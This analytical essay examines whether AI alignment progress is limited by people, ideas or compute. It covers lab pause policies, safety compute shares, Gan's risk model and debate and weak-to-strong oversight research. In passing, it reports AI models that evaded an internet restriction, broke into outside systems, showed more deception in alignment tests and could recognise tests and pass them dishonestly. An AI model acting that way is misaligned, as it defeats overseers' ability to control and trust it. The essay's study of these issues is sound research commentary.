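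More people can also save time when nobody knows which path is right. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* accepts Soares's premises and asks other researchers for techniques to do this. One answer is to pursue rival theories side by side. Suppose there are five theories, each takes four years to work out, and only one is correct. One group trying them in turn would need 12 years on average, while five groups working at the same time would need four. The extra staff can't shorten the work on the correct theory, but they save the years that a single group would have spent on the wrong ones.

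### A shortage of ideas

Five groups are useful only if there are five approaches worth trying, and researchers around MIRI doubt that there is even one. They describe new fields as moving from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. A company can put an enormous number of engineers to work on a sound framework, but they have nothing reliable to build on until somebody invents one. On this view, alignment is still near the beginning, and a laboratory that triples its alignment team will just get more work on the wrong problems.

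John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, proposed an explanation for this in a critical review of the field in December 2024. He compared his colleagues to a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He said researchers pick problems on which they can make visible progress, and their results attract money and newcomers to the same problems. He still wanted the field to recruit, but he wanted different people, such as physicists with enough technical depth to work where no established method exists.

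Aschenbrenner also complained that the field avoids its central difficulty, but he expected experiments on real models to produce the missing ideas. By 2024 he was arguing that the United States should build superintelligence before its rivals and muddle through on alignment if it had to. People who share MIRI's view replied that his plan needed several scientific breakthroughs within a few years, from a field that had moved more slowly than forecasters expected. They wanted governments to halt development of smarter-than-human AI, but still thought some people should do alignment research in several directions, because nobody could rule out a breakthrough.

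Researchers outside MIRI also have doubts about the field's progress. In a 2024 survey of alignment researchers, the most common response to the claim that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI was "somewhat disagree". Respondents could have disagreed because they thought the field was too small, too late or short of ideas, and the answer doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

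David Robinson, formerly of OpenAI, is more explicit. In an interview that thezvi quotes, he called alignment a science problem rather than an engineering one and said, "It's not that we haven't got the resources or we're not trying hard enough". His agreement is more interesting because he has no background in MIRI's theories and, as thezvi describes it, worries mostly about ordinary failures rather than extinction. However, he wrote about other people's safety research and didn't lead alignment research himself.

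He also thinks OpenAI should hire. In three and a half years there, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague with experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Such people wouldn't know how to align a superhuman system, but they might have noticed that a test environment had only one barrier between an AI agent and the internet.

Ideas may be scarce because too few people are looking for them. Suppose each person-year of competent work on the core problem has a 2% chance of producing the crucial idea. Ten people working for five years would have a 64% chance of finding it, and fifty people would almost certainly find it in the same time. If the chance per person-year is only 0.2%, those figures fall to about 10% and 39%. A handful of theorists have already failed for years, which makes the 2% figure less likely, but fifty people do much better than ten in either case.

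The lack-of-ideas argument is therefore mainly against hiring more people for the most popular kinds of work. It would count against hiring in general only if the number of people able to produce the missing ideas were roughly fixed, or if the ideas would come too late anyway. Wentworth's complaint about recruitment suggests that he doesn't believe the number is fixed.

### Whether a safety team can stop a model

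When Leike left OpenAI, he complained about the company's priorities and its allocation of computing power, and a larger team wouldn't necessarily have changed either. Some critics conclude that a safety team matters only if its findings can delay a model's launch. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that investors look for authority to pause, money to sustain the delay, and consequences for managers who bypass the rules. He wants companies to calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch.

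Anthropic has put much of this authority in writing. Its researchers assess each model before release, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the right to elect most of the directors, must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk. Outside shareholders would find it hard to enforce the trust's terms, because they would need at least 10% of the eligible votes for a year before they could sue.

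A small group still has the final say at Anthropic. The company's seven co-founders will keep 50.1% of the voting power after it sells shares to the public, according to The Indian Express (2026). thezvi reads the documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. A safety researcher at Anthropic can therefore argue for a delay, but needs the founders to act on it.

Anthropic could afford Sharma's 90 days. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, and had spent about $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the previous six months. Its bills are rising quickly, but a three-month delay wouldn't use up its cash. Losing customers is the greater danger. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so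 a company that skips a release soon has little that customers want.

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The old pledge was less absolute than often described. According to itbb, in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the duty to pause was implicit in the policy, and Anthropic had reserved the right from the start to revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them.

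Many people nonetheless believed the pledge was firm. One critic said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". That belief probably helped anyone inside the company who argued for a delay, and the revision weakened their position.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September it announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models, after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access. Both pauses followed incidents, so they are good evidence that OpenAI will stop after a failure, but weaker evidence that it would stop because a researcher predicted one.

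The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September is better evidence. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, Saachi Jain, the head of Safety Systems, reportedly said the model had done badly on alignment tests and shown more deception. If so, a safety team's findings helped stop a model that was days or weeks from release.

OpenAI probably gave up less by this decision than it seems, though. The model was also unreliable and often ignored instructions, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, so customers might have disliked it anyway. OpenAI also had another product ready, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it released the next day at a fifth of Astra's price. The decision would have been harder if the model had worked well for customers and failed only the alignment tests.

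Robinson's resignation essay appeared a few days later under the headline "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He objected to iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding its problems and then strengthening the safeguards. NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit* summarises his argument that this approach makes periodic failures inevitable and more serious as models improve. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes OpenAI's reply that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company's record in August and September supports that statement, but it also fits Robinson's complaint that OpenAI waits for something to go wrong.

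An OpenAI employee who posts as roon defended the practice. If scaling has become too dangerous, he argued, people will have learned this through iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, who once led AGI Readiness, agreed that some lessons come only from experience, but he objected to companies releasing models with known flaws, which speeds up shipping but teaches little. Joshua Achiam, the former head of Mission Alignment, agreed with Robinson that professional safety engineering wasn't well enough established in AI. The disagreement is largely about how serious a known flaw must be to delay a launch.

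Researchers have to find a flaw before anyone can act on it. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* describes a draft prospectus in which Anthropic admitted that models' possible awareness of being tested "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". An executive with full power to stop a release gains little from a test that the model can recognise and pass dishonestly. Giving safety staff more authority would increase the need for good alignment researchers, because their results would have to justify expensive decisions.

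Researchers must also feel free to report what they find. The Associated Press reported that the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed wrote that they feared the company's messages about their departure had discouraged open disagreement. Even if OpenAI is right that it dismissed them for other reasons, staff who can't see the evidence may become more cautious. Robinson concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies.

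### Calls for more time

In July 2026 employees of AI companies called for a slower pace of development in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar appeal on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that capabilities were growing faster than the industry's understanding of how to control them, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He wanted to gain "an extra year or two". Both appeals rest on the claim that safety work could catch up if capabilities grew more slowly.

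An extra year or two would be enough time for one or two projects like the ten-round debate experiment, but it would hardly help with a theory that needed 25 years. So Amodei's request makes most sense if the remaining work is largely experimental, and Soares and others around MIRI doubt that it is.

His proposals included giving outside evaluators the same access as employees and regulating advanced models in America. Until Congress acted, laboratories would coordinate voluntarily under a legal waiver from the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators this access.

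Anthropic won't slow down alone. It explained why in a June paper quoted in Wealth Professional's *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO*. Anthropic wrote that slowing AI to gain time "would likely be a good thing", but that everyone might be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. It said it would be prepared to slow or pause if other leading companies and governments agreed to the same conditions and outsiders could verify compliance. Verification would be difficult because training a model leaves far fewer traces than building a weapon. A summary by Fudan University describes the proposed pause as a buffer period for alignment research and for institutions to adapt. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that the paper appeared three days after Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares.

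Anthropic kept to this position in its public prospectus of 26 October. It warned investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals, according to Yeni Safak. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that the company will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will slow its models only as part of an industry-wide effort. He adds that its central business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if this fails. Anthropic also acknowledged that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list even unlikely dangers in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so that warning is not a forecast. Anthropic's refusal to slow down on its own is more informative, because it matches the February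 policy and what the company has done since.

Anthropic released a new flagship, Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei's essay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) describes the release as an attempt to keep pace with OpenAI. Anthropic has accepted some delays without waiting for its rivals to do the same. It suspended certain cybersecurity tests and riskier training exercises after its models broke into outside systems. According to The Indian Express, it also put off the first stage of training an advanced model by more than a month to better protect its technology against theft. That set Anthropic back, but preventing theft also protects its business. Neither delay shows that Anthropic would wait a year for alignment research.

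A delay produces research only if there are people to do it. A two-week pause gives a team of 25 about one person-year of work, which might be enough to repair a test environment but not to finish a chain of experiments. Two extra years would give 40 researchers 80 person-years and 120 researchers 240. A larger alignment team therefore gets more done with extra time, and adding researchers helps more when they have time to finish what they start.

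A slowdown would also give the field time to grow. If the September 2025 total of about 620 technical safety researchers kept rising by 21% a year, it would pass 900 after two years. Some newcomers would need most of that time to learn the work, and capabilities teams would probably grow as well unless the companies agreed to limit them.

The effect of a slowdown would depend on what the companies slowed. Delaying releases would give testers more time with each model before customers used it. But if the companies kept training stronger models and using them internally to build the next ones, the researchers overseeing those models would gain no time.

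## Whether people or compute is scarcer

A laboratory that wants faster alignment research can hire more researchers or give the ones it has more computing power. Economists describe choices like this with production functions, which are formulas that relate research inputs to output. The best-known estimates come from other fields, so a laboratory can't use them to work out how many alignment researchers to hire. But the formulas show what one would have to measure to find out.

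### What more researchers add

In the simplest formula, the speed of progress is proportional to the number of staff raised to a power, λ (lambda). Ten times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast if λ is 1, but only about 3.2 times as fast (the square root of 10) if λ is 0.5. A value below 1 makes sense when researchers duplicate each other's work or spend more time coordinating as the group grows.

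A low λ makes a small team less of a disadvantage, but it also makes hiring less effective. A group one-thirtieth the size of another works at one-thirtieth of its speed if λ is 1, but at about one-fifth if λ is 0.5. With λ at 0.5, a team of 25 would have to grow to 100 people to double its speed.

By contrast, if one person moves from a group of 900 capabilities researchers to a group of 30 alignment researchers, the proportional gain to alignment is about thirty times the proportional loss to capabilities, whatever λ is. This assumes that λ is the same for both groups and that the person is equally good at both jobs.

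The economist Charles Jones used a power like this in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) to allow for duplicated work. He pointed out that the number of American scientists and engineers doing research had grown about fivefold since 1950, yet the economy wasn't growing any faster. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, found the same pattern in individual fields. For example, keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling regularly took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

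These figures don't give a value for λ, because they also reflect discoveries getting harder as a field uses up the easy ones. Alignment is a young field and may still have easy discoveries left, or its central problem may have been hard from the start. Bloom and colleagues could study chips because engineers can count transistors, but alignment has no comparable measure of progress, so nobody can calculate its progress per researcher.

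Wu, Wang and Evans analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019). Small teams more often produced work that later authors cited without also citing the earlier work behind it, a sign that it had opened a new direction. Large teams more often developed recent ideas. This gives some support to the view that alignment needs new ideas more than it needs staff. But citations don't show whether an idea is right, and small teams may simply choose riskier questions. The study also compared teams rather than whole fields, and a laboratory could hire 90 researchers and still put them in thirty teams of three.

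### Adding compute

Staff aren't enough for research that involves training or testing large models. A second formula includes computing power:

Y = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/C)

Y is research output, L is staff and C is compute, and all three start at 1.

| Staff | Compute | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Just under 2 |

Doubling the staff raises output by a third, while doubling both staff and chips doubles it. Hiring alone can at most double output, because everyone shares the same chips. Buying chips without hiring has the same limit.

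At the start, neither people nor compute is the binding constraint, because increasing either one would raise output by the same amount. If the laboratory then quadruples its alignment staff but not their compute, doubling the staff again would add only 11% to output, while doubling compute would add 67%. The hiring has made compute the binding constraint. A laboratory that is short of people one year can therefore be short of compute the next.

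The formula assumes that people and chips are poor substitutes for each other. Another common formula multiplies the two inputs, each raised to a power, and puts no ceiling on output. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) attributes a version of this to Ryan Greenblatt, with powers of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. With compute fixed, doubling the staff would raise output by 46%, and ten times the staff would raise it about 3.5 times. The exact powers are uncertain because an AI model wrote the post as a summary of someone else's argument. The post is also about AI research in general rather than safety research in particular.

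Which formula to use depends on whether clever researchers can get by with fewer chips. Someone testing debate can sometimes replace an experiment that needs a lot of compute with a well-designed one on a small model. But to find out whether the largest model deceives its judges, they have to run that model.

### Anthropic's compute shares

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, posted in September 2026, gives the most direct figures on how much compute safety research gets. About 6% of the compute the company used for AI research and development in a sample week went to safety work. For research that AI systems carried out, the share was about 12%. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* dates the week to 13 to 20 July.

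Anthropic called the figures conservative. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, explains that Anthropic classed work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. A project like InstructGPT might therefore not have counted as safety. However, Anthropic itself decided which work was mainly about safety, and the figures cover only one week, which may not be typical.

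Safety's share of compute must have been below 6% in the research that AI systems didn't carry out. For example, if AI systems carried out research that used a fifth of the compute, safety's 12% of that fifth would be 2.4% of the total. The other 3.6% would have to come from the remaining four-fifths, where safety's share would be 4.5%. Safety's share may be lower there because large training runs use a great deal of compute and mostly serve capabilities. Safety researchers may also use AI agents more than their colleagues do.

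The 6% is a share of research compute, and much of the company's compute serves customers. It therefore isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's pledge of 20% of all the chips it had secured, or with the third of research spending that Bengio and colleagues want.

It also doesn't show that safety researchers are short of compute. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic cautioned that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. Someone developing a theory of oversight, for example, may need hardly any compute. A better sign of a shortage would be how often a company refuses its safety researchers' requests for compute. OpenAI's executives routinely refused such requests from the Superalignment team.

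Knowing the compute per person would help too, but calculating it requires headcounts that companies don't publish. The hypothetical laboratory described earlier has 1,000 researchers. If its 100 alignment researchers got 6% of the research compute, each would have a little over half as much as each of the other 900. If all 300 researchers in the broad count shared the same 6%, each would have only about 15% as much as each of the other 700.

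### What a new researcher costs

A rough calculation suggests that compute is a large part of the cost of a safety researcher. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. If 60% of that went to AI research, and 6% of the research share went to safety, safety work would have used about $200 million that quarter, or $1.7 million for each of the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai found. If Glass.ai missed two-thirds of the staff, the figure would still be about $560,000 each for the quarter, or more than $2 million a year.

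The 60% is a guess, and the calculation treats one week in July as typical of the previous quarter. But even if the result is several times too high, a laboratory that budgets only for a new researcher's salary may leave out much of what she needs to do the job.

According to The Indian Express, Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. The draft didn't disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research, and it described the returns on that spending as unclear. Anthropic also said that future demand for advanced AI would be limited "principally by the availability of compute". Chips used for safety therefore can't serve paying customers, which gives the company a commercial reason to keep safety's share of compute low.

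The evidence on hiring is older and mostly anecdotal. OpenAI reportedly couldn't find enough alignment researchers in 2023, but a year later its larger team was short of compute. The second formula predicts this change when a team grows faster than its supply of chips, though company politics may explain more of it.

According to a more recent comment in the same Barlark post, METR interviewed Anthropic researchers, and one of them was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", apparently because AI systems meant the researcher no longer had to wait for code. But METR reportedly expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the next twelve months, and the researcher may not work on safety. Without the original interviews, these comments are weak evidence either way.

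Better company data could settle part of this question. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide compute among uses and how much of their research spending goes to capital, such as chips, rather than to people. If a company reported both for its safety teams alone, outsiders could see whether compute per researcher was rising or falling. Chan and colleagues also point out that nobody knows whether AI tools have raised productivity more in safety teams or in other teams.

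*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to collect the compute figures. Companies would log every workload with the chip-hours it used, who ran it, and which model and data it involved. They would then publish how much of their compute went to capabilities research. In one invented example, that share falls from 66% to 20% when the company slows down.

Dean and Larsen think companies under pressure could cheat a basic version of this system, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean six percentage points of all compute, the error could be larger than the share Anthropic uses for safety. Such a system might be able to verify a large cut in capabilities research but not the doubling of a small safety budget.

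### Researchers outside the laboratories

Outside testers describe the shortage of compute more plainly. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, reports that larger tests use more and more compute and that some are becoming too expensive to build. Testers often share a single connection to an unreleased model and quickly reach its usage cap. Some said they now had days to study a model before its release, down from weeks.

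More staff would help outside testers only a little, because ten people sharing one capped connection can't run many more tests than five can. The company chooses how much access to give, so the cap doesn't necessarily mean that chips are scarce. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with companies that give them access voluntarily. He thought the short deadlines, limited access and expensive tests all resulted from this.

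Some costs have nothing to do with staff or chips. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, was asked to build a harder cybersecurity test based on unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would have to bid against governments for it.

These testers mostly measure dangerous abilities and lack the access that laboratory staff have. Their complaints are good evidence about outside evaluation but don't show that alignment teams inside the laboratories face the same limits.

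### A fixed share of a growing supply

Laboratories are adding chips much faster than the field is adding researchers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million two years later. If safety research had received a constant 5% of this compute, it would have gone from the equivalent of 5,000 H100s to 85,000.

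Suppose staff and compute started in balance, safety's share of compute stayed the same, and alignment staff grew by 21% a year, the estimated growth rate of technical safety research. The formula with the ceiling implies that, after two years, doubling the staff would raise output by about 85% and doubling compute would raise it by only 4%, so people would be scarcer than compute.

However, Epoch AI also reports that the compute used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year. If alignment researchers have to train and test models of that size, each experiment uses more compute every year, and 17 times the chips may be enough for only roughly the same number of experiments. If small models give reliable answers, the extra chips allow many more experiments, and the laboratory soon runs short of people to design them. So whether people or compute is scarcer depends partly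 on whether results from small models carry over to large ones.

Outside researchers don't automatically share in this growth. Epoch AI says the price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30% in 2026, and names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes. Those laboratories had more chips than ever, but a university group with a fixed budget could rent fewer chip-hours as the price rose.

### Gan's model of compute and catastrophe

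In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) assumes that compute is scarce and asks what moving some of it to safety would achieve. A hypothetical laboratory initially uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Gan studies the 18 months from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms the best human experts. The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI during this period.

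The speed of capabilities research grows with the square root of its compute. If the laboratory halved the share of compute it gives this research, progress would initially fall to about 71% of its normal speed. But the laboratory's total compute doubles every six months, so it would reach the endpoint only 4.1 months late.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces all later risk by the same proportion. Half of the initial rate of learning needs no dedicated compute, because the laboratory also learns from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's compute share, s:

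Learning speed = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/5%)

Raising the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by about 20%, and raising it to 14.8% speeds it up by 36%.

Risk accumulates with every month that a model is in use and with every increase in capability. Slowing capabilities research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous models arrive, but it also leaves the laboratory running risky models for longer.

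Gan then caps customers' losses at 11.5% of the value they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Within that limit, the laboratory can raise safety's share to 14.8% by cutting customers' share to 35.2%, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%.

The risk falls to 51% if the laboratory does most of this safety work early. More than a third of all compute goes to safety at first, and the share returns to 5% halfway through the rise in capability. What the laboratory learns early protects against nearly all the later risk, and customers lose less because the early models are weaker and the laboratory has fewer chips. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach cuts it to 14%.

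These percentages follow from the model's assumptions, not from measurements. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan set the effectiveness of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut that risk to 40%, a figure also based on the forecasters' judgment. The model can't show that safety research works, because it assumes that a year of research would prevent nearly half of the catastrophes.

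Gan reports results under other assumptions. In each case below, the laboratory raises safety's share to about 14.5% by reducing the customers' share, and keeps it there.

| Assumption | Risk with 5% for safety | Risk with about 14.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Main version of the model | 75% | 58% |
| Safety research is 1.5 times as effective | 51% | 31% |
| Learning depends on the amount of safety compute, not just its share | 59% | 35% |
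| Safety compute also speeds up capabilities | 75% | 59% |
| Knowledge only partly carries over to stronger models | 87% | 77% |
| Danger continues after the 18 months | Almost 100% | 99% |

In the main version, knowledge gained on weak models remains fully useful on strong ones, an assumption many alignment researchers doubt. The danger also ends once AI surpasses the best experts, on the theory that a system still under control at that point could help align its successors. If the danger continues past that point, the extra compute hardly changes the result.

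Gan also asks whether customers or capabilities researchers should give up the compute. In the model, slowing capabilities research is the smaller sacrifice for a given reduction in risk if that research uses more than about 64% of all compute, because losing one percentage point of compute then delays progress less. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. If all of that were capabilities research, slowing it would be the better choice in the model, but the 73% also includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

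None of the model's formulas includes researchers. Gan assumes that the laboratory can make good use of three times as much safety compute, whether or not it has enough people to choose experiments and interpret results. AI agents might do some of that work, especially since the scenario begins with automated coding.

If skilled people were scarce, the extra compute would probably bring smaller returns. Gan tests this case by lowering the exponent in the learning formula from 0.5 (a square root) to 0.2. Nearly tripling safety's compute would then speed up learning by 12% instead of 36%. In this case, slowing capabilities research becomes about as good a source of safety compute as taking it from customers, even if customers could use every chip freed by ending capabilities research. The delay gives the laboratory more months to learn, including from the half of safety research that needs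 no dedicated compute.

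## What small teams have found out about scalable oversight

Thirty-three people wrote five of the best-known papers on scalable oversight and the preference training behind it. Two of the papers came from OpenAI's short-lived Superalignment team. Small teams have a very good record on output per person.

Three of the five papers cover preference training, the original debate proposal and AI critics. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained large models on labels produced by small ones. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had people and language models judge debates about stories the judges couldn't read. All five papers predate 2025, so the table includes what came of them.

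| Work | Authors | Who supervised | Task | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | 6 | Mostly contractors | Simulated robots and Atari games | Standard training for chat assistants |
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | 3 | A simple image classifier | Recognising handwritten digits | New theory, and trials with people |
| Burns and colleagues, 2023 | 12 | Small language models | Text questions, chess puzzles, predicting preferences | More theory and experiments |
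| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | 10 | People and language models | Questions about short stories | Further trials in 2026 |
| McAleese and colleagues, 2024 | 6 | Contractors with AI critics | Finding errors in short programs | No published test of a model trained with the critics' help |

### Learning from preferences

The 2017 experiments needed little human labour. A system trained on 700 human comparisons learned eight simulated robotics tasks nearly as well as one trained on the true score. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for labour at the American minimum wage.

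The Atari results were mixed, however. With 5,500 human comparisons, the system matched or beat ordinary training on some of the seven games, but on Qbert it never learned to finish the first level. Short clips of Qbert can be confusing, so the people comparing them may not have known which clip was better. If so, this was an early, harmless case of the problem scalable oversight is supposed to solve.

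Collecting all the feedback at the start caused another failure. A system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of what people wanted, and the system optimised that part. People therefore had to keep giving feedback as the system's behaviour changed.

### Debate from 2018 to 2026

Irving and colleagues explained the appeal of debate with a problem about prime numbers. Suppose one system states how many primes are below a million. If the total is wrong, its count for the lower or upper half must also be wrong. Its opponent says which half, the first system divides that half again, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check.

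The only experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used a simple task. A program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose which pixels to show it. The paper left trials with human judges to later researchers, whose first results were discouraging. Two studies by Alicia Parrish and colleagues in 2022 found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard reading questions. A study in 2023 found no benefit when language models did the debating.

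Khan and colleagues, ten authors from six organisations, got much better results. Their judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they couldn't see. Two language models with access to the full text argued for opposite answers over three rounds. A tool marked any quotation that matched the story exactly, and the researchers told judges to trust only those quotations. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

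| Help given to the judge | Accuracy of human judges | Accuracy of model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

When the researchers selected for more persuasive arguments in debates, judges became more accurate, because the debater with the true answer gained more from the selection than its opponent did. With only one adviser, more persuasive arguments made judges less accurate. These results support the central claim of the 2018 proposal, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for questions about short stories.

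The comparison with a single adviser is a little unfair, because an assistant that is usually right would mislead people less often than one assigned the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also points out that people usually review one model's answer without a second model to dispute it.

A more serious limit is that the judges lacked only the text of the story and could understand any passage a debater quoted. The reviewer with 40,000 lines of code can already look up every line, but she may not understand what she finds. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that without verified quotations a lying debater could invent a different story.

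A trial from October 2026 used harder material. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports five experiments, with 507 people in total, on ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028). The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value for that increase is 1.0, so it is no evidence of a real effect.

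The results for weaker AI judges ranged from clear improvements in accuracy to declines. Khan and colleagues' model judges had gained 28 percentage points. The difference may be because weak models can use verified quotations more easily than scientific arguments. The performance of model judges matters because people can't judge every debate a laboratory would need for training, and the 2018 proposal relied on models to predict human verdicts in most of them.

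Other work from 2026 also has mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests how well a weak judge can label a stronger model's answers for training when it sees a debate, hears from a single adviser, or sees only the answer. It favours debate, which is encouraging because a laboratory would actually use those labels. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* argues that judges' biases undermine the method. It uses scripted debates that keep the facts and conclusion of each speech fixed while changing how the speaker connects them.

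### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Very small groups have also improved the theory of debate. The original proposal assumed that an honest debater could do an impossibly large amount of computing. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols that an honest debater can win with a manageable amount, even against a dishonest opponent with far more computing power.

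Another problem remained, because the opponent in the example about counting primes has to know which half is wrong. Suppose a system falsely claims that some enormous number is prime. It divides the claim into many smaller ones, each that the number has no divisor in a certain range up to its square root. If the number is the product of two huge primes, only the claim about the range containing the smaller prime is false. Finding that range could take more time than any computer has. The honest opponent knows that the argument may contain a flaw but can't point to it, so the dishonest system wins.

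Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the rules to deal with it. One system, the prover, still breaks its argument into steps. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each step is true instead of having to name the false one. If one step in 100 is false and the estimator can't identify it, the estimator can give every step a 99% probability. The prover can't identify the false step either, so it can't gain by showing that one of these estimates is badly wrong.

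The proof needs further assumptions, including that small errors in the estimates don't change the final answer much. Some arguments won't meet that condition. For example, a single line can make a 40,000-line program disastrous, so a slightly wrong estimate for that line could change the verdict on the whole program.

The protocol therefore solves a mathematical version of the problem but does not show how well people and trained models would follow it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of ways to make AI agents reliable, describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical, with few tests at scale. The survey says it is too early to rank debate against other oversight methods for agents that companies already use.

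### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns and colleagues, all twelve of them at OpenAI, ran the weak-to-strong experiment in three steps.

1. They trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on half of a set of questions with correct answers, then had it answer the other half. Its answers included mistakes.
2. They trained a large model, the strong student, on the supervisor's answers.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision.

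Their main measure was the performance gap recovered, the share of the distance between the supervisor and the perfectly supervised model that the student covers:

Gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (perfectly supervised model − supervisor)

If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time and the perfectly supervised model is right 90% of the time, the gap between them is 30 percentage points. A student that copied its supervisor would score 60% and recover none of the gap. A student that scored 75% would recover half of it, because (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, and one that scored 84% would recover 80%.

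Recovering a large share of the gap shows that a student outperformed its supervisor, but not that anyone should rely on it. With these invented accuracies, the student that recovers 80% of the gap still gives a wrong answer 16% of the time. On an easier task, another student might also recover 80% but be wrong only 2% of the time.

The results varied a great deal between tasks.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
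|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of text questions | Often above 50% for the largest students, but about 25% with the smallest supervisor | Training the student to trust its own answers, which raised the 25% to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the two models were close in size | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | First training the student on the answers without the rankings, which added 10 to 20 percentage points |

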